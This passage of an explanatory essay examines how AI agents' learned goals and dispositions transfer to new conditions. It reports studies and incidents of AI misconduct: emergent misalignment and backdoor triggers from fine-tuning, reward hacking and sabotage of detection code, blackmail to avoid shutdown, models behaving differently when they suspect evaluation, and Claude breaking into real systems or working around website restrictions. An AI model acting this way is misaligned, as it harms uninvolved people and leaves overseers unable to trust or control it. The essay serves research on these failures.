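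change = (1.43 − goal's old value) × (object's similarity to the goal) / (goal's similarity to itself)

The similarities also come from the data and are the same for all agents. If an agent trains on a red cross, the cross's value in the fitted model rises by 2.81, from −1.38 to 1.43. A blue cross receives 63% of this gain and a red diamond 29%, which brings their values to 0.57 and −0.94. If the agent then meets a blue cross and a red diamond in the same maze, it should reach the cross first 56% of the time, the diamond first 12%, and neither 32%.

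The formula also explains blocking. If earlier training has already raised the value of red things, the value of a red cross starts close to the target, so the cross shape acquires little value.

Brown and Young measured the fit by KL divergence, which is zero for a perfect prediction and grows as the predicted probabilities move away from the observed frequencies. The table compares their model with simpler ones. The last column leaves out near-ties.

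| Prediction based on | KL divergence | Preferred object correct |
|---|---|---|
| Full training history | 0.151 | 88% |
| Same, ignoring the order of the stages | 0.153 | 87% |
| Last training stage only | 0.204 | 77% |
| Equal probability for every outcome | 0.368 | – |
| Scores fitted to each agent's own choices | 0.092 | – |

The scores in the last row use the choices they are meant to predict, so they show roughly the best that any model of this form could do. The full model achieved 79% of the possible improvement over equal probabilities. It did almost as well on training histories that Brown and Young had left out of the fitting (0.153). When they fitted it only to agents with one stage of training, it still predicted the choices of agents with two stages far better than equal probabilities did (0.185 against 0.378). Its accuracy in predicting the preferred object was less impressive,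 at 79%, excluding attempts in which the agent reached neither object.

So goals can be partly predictable even where they are wrong. But using the model requires knowing which features matter for a given kind of network, and these seem to vary. Brown and Young's agents usually followed shape more than colour, whereas the agent with the yellow gem did the opposite. All 298 agents also had the same design, were each trained only once, and pursued objects whose features could simply be added up.

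### Narrow training with broad effects

In language models, researchers have studied dispositions rather than goals such as reaching a coin. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant gives a user insecure code without mentioning the flaws. They then asked the model questions unrelated to code. On eight selected questions, about 20% of its answers were misaligned. For example, it praised the idea of AI ruling over humans or offered dangerous advice. The original model almost never gave such answers. On a larger set of questions that the researchers had fixed in advance, the fine-tuned model's rate was about 6%.

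They named the effect emergent misalignment, and their controls are more informative than the headline rate. Training on secure code did not produce it, so fine-tuning on code alone was not the cause. Training on insecure code did not produce it either when the user asked for the code for a good reason, such as a computer security class. The assistant wrote the same sort of code as in the original insecure dataset, and only the apparent intention differed.

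A disposition can spread to new subjects and still depend on the conditions in which the model learned it. When the training examples contained insecure code only after a certain trigger phrase, the model gave misaligned answers about half the time with the phrase and less than 0.1% of the time without it. A tester who didn't know the phrase would have found nothing wrong. Other models, trained on sequences of numbers with sinister associations, misbehaved only when the question was formatted like the training data.

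Developers could accidentally produce an effect similar to that of training on secretly insecure code. A model trained by reinforcement learning to write programs may learn to reward hack, or get a high score without doing the task, for instance by making a program exit before the tests can fail. In 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, studied this by giving a pretrained model documents describing such tricks and then training it in coding environments from Anthropic's production training in which the tricks worked.

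When the model learned to cheat on coding tasks, it also behaved worse on tests of other kinds of misconduct. When it was asked to work on code for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the work in 12% of cases. Safety training with ordinary chat conversations then made it behave well in chat-like tests, but it continued to misbehave in tasks where it acted as an agent.

When the researchers told the model during training that reward hacking was acceptable, it still cheated almost whenever it could, but its other misconduct fell by 75% to 90%. This technique, known as inoculation prompting, changes what the same behaviour implies, as did the request for insecure code for a class.

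### Does a skill survive a change of disposition?

Inoculation prompting is useful only if the model keeps its skills when developers remove the instruction used in training. For example, a model that learned to program while told that cheating was fine has to program equally well when told to be honest.

A small exploratory experiment tested a simpler version of this with OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b. The model learned two tasks at once, each in a different style, for example answering questions about recent news in plain text and solving a table puzzle in bold type. The experiment then measured how well the model did each task in the other style. A performance gap of 0 meant the skill transferred completely, and a gap of 1 meant the model could no longer do the task at all.

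On these two tasks, the skill transferred almost completely between bold and plain text, and between a hesitant and a confident tone. It transferred less well between answering with written reasoning and answering without it. When a model was trained to answer news questions after reasoning, its direct answers fell steadily further behind its reasoned ones. The questions only required recalling a fact, so the model had apparently come to rely on reasoning it did not strictly need.

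With chess puzzles, which were much harder, even a change of typeface or tone caused a substantial performance gap. Late in training, the model kept improving in its trained style while getting worse in the other. This may mean that difficult skills are more closely tied to the style in which a model learns them, but chess also differed from the other tasks in other ways, including answer length.

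The model often didn't switch styles when instructed, and kept writing in bold for the task it had learned in bold. The results exclude the later stages of training, when the model followed the instruction less than half the time. The model had learned to associate the style with the task instead of the instruction. If the same happened with inoculation prompting, a model might keep cheating in programming tasks after the permission to cheat was removed. But these experiments used supervised training, so they don't show whether reinforcement learning would have the same effect.

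### Teaching good behaviour

Developers want a small amount of good training to spread widely, the reverse of emergent misalignment. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tried several ways of achieving this at Anthropic in *Teaching Claude Why*. They mostly tested the model as an agent in fictional dilemmas where it could do something seriously wrong, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. The versions of Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Haiku 4.5 they trained had finished pretraining before Anthropic published the blackmail scenario, so the models could not have recognised it from pretraining data.

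The obvious remedy was to train on similar dilemmas. The table shows how often Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved, averaged over tests of blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime.

| Additional training | Tokens | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas, with good behaviour | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, with good behaviour and ethical reasoning | 30 million | about 3% |
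| More of the same | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face dilemmas of their own | 3 million | about 1% |

The second row shows surprisingly weak near transfer. Training the model on about 10,000 examples of an assistant resisting nearly the same temptation reduced the model's misbehaviour by only a third. Examples that also explained why the assistant resisted reduced it much more.

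However, training on similar dilemmas did not improve the model's results in separate automated audits, which look for many kinds of misconduct. A developer who looked only at the dilemma tests would have thought the problem was almost solved. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model trained on such dilemmas, had a blackmail rate near zero but misbehaved far more often than later models in situations unlike its training.

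The advice data transferred much further. In these conversations, the model advises a user who faces an ethical problem, whereas in the tests the model faces the problem itself and has to act. Yet this training matched the best result on the dilemmas with a twenty-eighth of the data, and the resulting model also did best in the audits. The result depended on the quality of the answers. Kutasov and colleagues normally had Claude rewrite each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should think and act. Without this step, the misbehaviour rate was 19%, little better than with no additional training.

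The researchers also trained models on documents about the constitution and on stories about AIs that behave admirably. None of the stories was specifically about blackmail. In one experiment, training on a large set of these texts lowered the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. The benefit of such documents lasted through later reinforcement learning.

Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, found that documents of this kind can determine what a model learns from later examples. They trained two models on documents describing different principles, then gave both the same alignment training, and the models ended up with different values. Similarly, what Brown and Young's maze agents learned from their second goal depended on their first.

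Training methods developed using test results can improve behaviour beyond those tests. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), AI agents developed training methods to address ten problems, including deception and flattery. The best methods also worked on a benchmark the agents had not used, in behavioural audits and on models up to 4.7 times as large. The agents had to improve several benchmarks at once, which may have ruled out methods that fix only one test.

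Despite such successes, Lindsey (2026) wrote in Anthropic's *Interpretability team priorities update*, seven months after *Teaching Claude Why*, that alignment training "often generalizes poorly". According to Lindsey, efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

### Why unwanted dispositions might spread more easily

Part of the contrast may come from judging good and bad behaviour by different standards. The model that Betley and colleagues trained on insecure code gave acceptable answers to about 80% of the selected questions, yet people agree that its bad disposition spread. A safety method that worked in 80% of new situations would look like a failure. A fair comparison, which none of the studies above made, would teach the same model a good habit and a bad one, with equal amounts of data in the same format, and measure how far each transfers.

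If the difference is real, one explanation is that a model learns what sort of character would behave as its training examples do. An assistant that secretly gives people dangerous code is probably malicious in other ways, whereas one that supplies it for a class is not. This explanation fits the controls in both studies of emergent misalignment better than any based on the behaviour alone. It also suggests why good examples can teach so little. An assistant that doesn't blackmail anyone might be principled, or it might not have noticed the opportunity. If the examples include its reasons, only the principled character fits, and adding reasons reduced misbehaviour in the dilemma tests from 15% to 3%.

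Kutasov and colleagues favour another explanation for the blackmail. Claude's safety training then consisted mostly of chat, so when the model had to act as an agent, it fell back on what it had learned in pretraining, including science fiction about dangerous AIs. On this view, the bad behaviour was the model's default in situations the safety training hadn't covered, and hadn't spread from another regime. As evidence, they found that Claude misbehaved more when the AI in the scenario had a different name, and that training on stories about good AIs helped even when the later fine-tuning stayed the same.

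They also considered whether rewards in the rest of Claude's training had encouraged the misconduct, and largely rejected this because alignment kept improving during reinforcement learning. But that experiment used environments designed to teach harmlessness, so it provides little evidence about environments that teach programming, where MacDiarmid and colleagues had shown that exploitable tests can cause this kind of harm. The success of the stories doesn't rule out rewards as the cause either, since a remedy can work without addressing what caused the problem.

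Gaps in safety training can't by themselves explain emergent misalignment. Before fine-tuning, GPT-4o answered the same questions well, and it still did after fine-tuning on secure code. Something in the insecure examples must have pushed it towards bad behaviour. But the two explanations are compatible if the model learns a range of characters in pretraining and later training makes some of them more likely.

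The spread may also partly reflect an unnatural way of training. A model fine-tuned on one narrow kind of text gets no training that would preserve the rest of its behaviour, while developers usually mix safety training with much other material. Interpretability researchers have found that narrow fine-tuning, including the kind that causes emergent misalignment, leaves conspicuous traces of its subject in a model's activations. Mixing ordinary pretraining text into the data removed most of these traces, which suggests overfitting. The researchers did not show that the mixture also removes the bad behaviour, and overfitting would not explain why changing the user's stated reason makes such a difference.

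## Evidence from systems in use

In the experiments so far, researchers chose the new regime. Systems in use encounter changes that nobody selected for study, such as when a programmer gives a coding agent an unfamiliar task or a household robot encounters an unusual drawer. Observing these systems can reveal failures that no test designer thought of.

The evidence is harder to interpret, though. There is rarely a second run that differs in only one condition. Outsiders usually don't know what the system was trained on, so they can't tell which tasks are new to it. Most reports also come from the companies that built the systems, and those companies decide what to look for and what to publish.

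### Uneven success inside a laboratory

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026) estimates how often coding agents finish the tasks the company's researchers give them. The table shows the main figures, as reported in EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). These figures count only tasks the agents completed without human intervention.

| Task | Period | Success |
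|---|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs for problems | August to mid-October | 79% |
| Writing code that runs and serves models | August to mid-October | 25% |
| Work that would take a person 2 to 4 hours | March → October | 23% → 46% |
| Work that would take a person 4 to 8 hours | March → October | 13% → 35% |

The percentages alone don't show that the agents' skill at one of the first two jobs failed to transfer to the other, even though both jobs are part of developing models at the same company. Writing serving code may be harder, and there is no native expert in it to compare with. There is also no lower baseline. If three-quarters of training runs go smoothly, an agent that always reports "no problem" would be right 75% of the time, so 79% could reflect a lot of skill or very little, depending on how OpenAI scores success.

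The scoring method adds more uncertainty. In an earlier report from September, also called *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI used an AI agent to judge whether each task had succeeded, and excluded tasks with uncertain outcomes. The company has since updated its method, but a hypothetical example shows how much such exclusions can matter. Suppose 40 of every 100 tasks are uncertain. A 79% success rate on the other 60 means about 47 successes, so the true rate for all 100 could be anywhere from 47% to 87%. For a 25% success rate, the range is 15% to 55%, which overlaps with the first.

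Researchers also choose which tasks to delegate, so the rise since March could reflect better agents, easier tasks or both. An agent that never improved, and always completed 60% of easy tasks and 10% of hard ones, would succeed 23% of the time if 26% of its tasks were easy. If its users learned what it was good at and gave it easy tasks 72% of the time, it would succeed 46% of the time. These two rates match OpenAI's figures for two-to-four-hour work. OpenAI cautions that changes in delegation may have contributed to the rise.

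Such a large shift towards easy work seems unlikely, since OpenAI's September report found that researchers were delegating longer and higher-level tasks as the year went on. The agents have probably improved, but these figures can't show by how much. Testing October's agents on a fixed sample of March's tasks would measure the improvement.

Human help can also hide failures in everyday use. According to the September report, people had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks over the previous six months. A laboratory can get good results from an agent that often goes wrong in unfamiliar work if someone notices and redirects it.

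This unevenness still matters in practice, because a manager who has watched agents monitor training runs successfully has little basis for trusting them with serving code, even though the two jobs may look similar. Lv and colleagues' agents also had trouble with a task that looked familiar.

### A test is also a regime

Developers test a model before release because they expect it to behave similarly in use. But a test is also a regime, and the model may detect from its artificial details that it is being tested. If the model's behaviour depends on this, good behaviour in the test may not transfer to use.

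The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models before release, examined a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (AISI, 2026) reports that in 96% of cases the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as its developers intend. Anthropic says that this frequent suspicion makes the model's real-world behaviour harder to predict.

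A calculation shows why. Suppose that a model behaves well in all of 1,000 test cases. If every case were informative about its behaviour in use, we could say with 95% confidence that it misbehaves in fewer than 0.3% of such cases. But if it suspected a test in 960 of them, only 40 cases show what it does without that suspicion. Forty successes in a row are compatible with a misbehaviour rate of up to

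1 − 0.05^(1/40) ≈ 7%

Even this assumes that the 40 cases are typical, and that a model which doesn't mention a test doesn't suspect one.

The calculation is a worst case, because a model that suspects a test may still act as it would otherwise. Anthropic has some evidence on this from interpretability tools, which it used to look for cases where a model's awareness of being tested was connected to something the model did (cheema, 2026, *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*). It found such a connection in 43% of the audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models.

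That makes it more plausible that the model's suspicion of being tested affects its behaviour. However, cheema complains that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how much this awareness changes behaviour, or in which direction. Researchers could test this by weakening the model's internal representation of being tested and running the same cases again, much as Bush and colleagues edited their Sokoban agent's plans.

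Suspicion could make a model behave better or worse. A model may be more careful if it expects to be graded, but more reckless if it thinks the people around it are simulated. The second possibility arose in July 2026, when Claude Mythos 5 attacked real people during one of AISI's cybersecurity tests. The model tried to reach these people, who had nothing to do with the test, through software they relied on.

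In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in simulation. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. Other companies' models gave similar results, though the problem was most prominent in Mythos 5.

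Models in the physics tests and in *ICLWorld* also often failed to act on what they could state correctly, but those failures resulted only in a wrong answer or an unfinished task. Asking a model whether an action is acceptable is therefore a poor substitute for observing what it does.

Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators treat bad behaviour in a test as important evidence of misalignment, even if the model's reasoning includes the claim that nothing is real. This seems right, since the model gave the same justification when its targets were real. Good behaviour deserves less weight when the model suspects it is being tested, because the suspicion may have caused it.

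Newer models behaved better than Mythos 5 when tested after the incident. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether the cause was improved training or awareness of being evaluated. An improvement from training might carry over to real use, whereas one from awareness would depend on artificial details of the test, much as a Pong agent can rely on the opponent's paddle as a shortcut. More tests that the models can recognise would not settle the disagreement, since both explanations predict good results.

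### When the simulation was real

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four other incidents that came close to being accidental one-condition tests. In each, Claude was taking part in a cybersecurity exercise and was told in its instructions that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected it to the open internet. Each time, it then gained unauthorised access to real systems belonging to other organisations.

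Claude was given the instructions for an ordinary exercise, but the systems it acted on were real. Breaking in is the assigned task in a simulation, but on the internet it harms somebody. As in Taylor and Stone's corridor, the old policy is exactly wrong in the new regime. Unlike the corridor agent, which could not know that the reward had moved, Claude had evidence that it was on the real internet. Anthropic found that Claude tended to disregard or misinterpret this evidence, and that it was willing to take harmful actions in narrow pursuit of a task.

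One possible explanation is that Claude had learned to believe such instructions because they had always been true in its earlier exercises. Outsiders can't check this without the training data. A controlled test would run the same exercise in a sealed copy of the internet, with and without the false statement, and measure how much evidence the model needs before it stops.

The incidents also show how much a count of failures depends on the search. Anthropic first scanned about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. It later found a fourth in a set of transcripts with internet access that the first search had missed. It then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts, of which an automated first stage flagged 9.2 million for Claude to review. This search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or greater severity. A rate of four in 481 million would be reassuring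 but meaningless, because the model probably had no comparable opportunity to fail in most of those transcripts.

### Working around restrictions on live websites

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) describes further cases, which took place on real websites, including some that belonged to US government agencies. Claude ran commands on a server that it had no permission to control, submitted a sensitive form that it should have left alone, obtained data that required an access token or a fee, and exceeded the limits on its own tool for reading web pages. In most cases, it worked around a restriction instead of stopping.

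Anthropic says the cases it has identified had minimal real-world impact and considers them significantly less severe than the earlier cybersecurity incidents. It still suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

In these cases, the agents seem to have carried a disposition from one regime into another where it is inappropriate. An obstacle in a programming exercise is usually part of the problem, and the agent often earns its reward by getting past it. On a live website, a restriction is usually somebody's decision about who may do what. An agent that has learned to find another way, but not when to give up, would treat both alike.

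Two experiments make this explanation plausible. Lv and colleagues' agent, which had never earned a reward for stopping, made up answers, and MacDiarmid and colleagues' reward-hacking model also misbehaved in other ways. In both experiments, though, the researchers knew what the training had contained, whereas Anthropic's cases don't include a comparison with a copy of Claude that had trained differently. Claude may instead have mistaken the restrictions for technical faults or believed it was in a simulation, and either mistake could produce the same actions.

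These case reports establish that this behaviour occurs outside purpose-built tests, but not how often, since nobody has counted how many times Claude met a restriction and stopped.

### Robots in unfamiliar homes

Robotics provides the most encouraging field evidence. In 2025 the company Physical Intelligence introduced π0.5, the policy that other researchers later tested on LIBERO's simulated tables. Its training data included about 400 hours of recordings from mobile robots in roughly 100 homes. The company then tested robots controlled by π0.5 in three real homes that were not in the data, on chores such as putting dishes in the sink or laundry in a basket.

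The robots succeeded consistently at a variety of these chores, many of which took several minutes and required moving several objects. The score was the share of steps completed, so a robot that put half the dishes in the sink earned about 50%. This measure is generous if the goal is to finish the whole chore, but the results show that much of the behaviour transferred to rooms and furniture that were not in the training data.

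Physical Intelligence also ran a controlled comparison in mock kitchens and bedrooms, varying the number of training locations from 3 to 104. Performance generally rose with the number of locations. At 104, the policy did nearly as well as a control that had trained on data from the test rooms. This small difference is better evidence of transfer than the home visits alone, because the control shows how well a policy does when it has trained in the rooms where it is tested.

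A hundred homes is far fewer than the 10,000 levels that agents needed in some Procgen games. The difference probably comes from the rest of π0.5's training, which included data from other kinds of robots and images from the web. When the company left these sources out but kept all 104 locations, performance fell sharply. The trials also varied the rooms and objects but not the type of chore, so they don't conflict with π0.5's failure on the new goals in *LIBERO-PRO*.

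A successor, π*0.6, learned partly from its own practice and human corrections. Physical Intelligence reported in late 2025 that this more than doubled the rate of work on some of the hardest tasks and roughly halved failures. In one trial, the robot folded unfamiliar laundry in a new home for over two hours without interruption. However, it had already practised folding extensively, and a single run does not show how often it would succeed in other homes.

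### What no experiment matches

The robot trial results are consistent with the experiments that vary the number of training situations, and the website cases resemble the experiments on agents that never learned to stop. Some features of real use have no close counterpart in the experiments.

Users adapt to the agent. OpenAI's researchers, for example, can learn which jobs go well and delegate more of them, so the agent's regime changes in response to its successes. Measured success in use could therefore rise even if the agent transferred no better than before. In nearly all the transfer experiments, by contrast, the test tasks stay the same whatever the agent does.

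METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times their historical rate. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) notes that such gains may not transfer to research with less clear goals, and that OpenAI's researchers still criticise their agents' judgement. Such transfer is difficult to test because people may disagree for months about whether a research decision was good.

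Experiments are also too small to detect rare failures. If an agent does something harmful once in 100,000 tasks, a 1,000-task test has only a 1% chance of detecting it. At that rate, an agent in use would do it about 100 times in 10 million tasks.
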